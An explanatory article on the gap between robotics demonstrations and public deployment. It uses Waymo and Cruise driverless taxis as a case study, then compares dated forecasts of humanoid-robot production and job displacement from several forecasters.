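Driverless taxis show how long it can take to get from a demonstration to a public service. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in October 2020 the project's successor, Waymo, opened a public service without safety drivers near Phoenix. Waymo gave about 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025 and about 400,000 by early 2026, in six American metropolitan areas. At that pace, rides double about every 15 months. Most American cities still had no service in early 2026, more than 20 years after the race.

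One accident can undo years of work. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Customers could accept mistakes from a home robot that they wouldn't accept from a self-driving taxi, because a badly folded towel hurts nobody, and the robot's maker could improve it after the sale. But the home robot's task is harder. A driving system controls little more than steering and speed, on roads with standard signs and rules, while a humanoid has to coordinate dozens of joints among objects it has never seen. An AGI might learn to drive or fold laundry within months, but it would still need time to gather enough miles or hours of operation to convince a regulator that serious accidents were rare.

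### Dated forecasts

LEAP's AGI date of 2050 leaves out physical work, so it can't serve as a forecast for robots. Forecasts that do cover robots range widely:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | September 2025 | Plenty of humanoids in 15 years, but unlike today's |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 3 billion humanoids by 2060 |
| Denain and Rivière | April 2026 | Output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
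| Leopold Aschenbrenner | November 2026 | Robots could make asteroid mining profitable by the early 2030s |

Bank of America's forecast implies slower growth than the others, even though its number sounds extreme. Reaching it from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would take 17.5 doublings in 35 years, or one every two years. Most of the uncertainty is about whether that growth would last that long.

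Mint describes a letter from Aschenbrenner to his fund's investors. He expects AGI in 2027 or 2028, which could leave robots only a few years to open a mine in space. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years to bring back about 120 grams of material from an asteroid, and better robots would not make the journey much shorter. His forecast of cheaper construction is more plausible, since builders could use robots as soon as the robots worked.

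Forecasters on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree about how soon robots will affect these jobs. One expects effects soon because robot companies are targeting this work. Another calls humanoids experimental, slow and expensive. Rivière, who also forecasts there, points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take many robots. About two million would be enough if each matched a person's pace for 20 hours a day, but it would take 14 million if each worked at half that pace for a normal working week.

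Brooks expects a much slower transformation, since technologies that reshaped the economy each took more than 50 years of large-scale use. Robots could spread faster because they fit into existing buildings and use existing tools. But companies will not build factories for millions of humanoids while the machines fail at nearly half the chores they have practised. If controllers become reliable, Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that production could reach millions a year about three years later.
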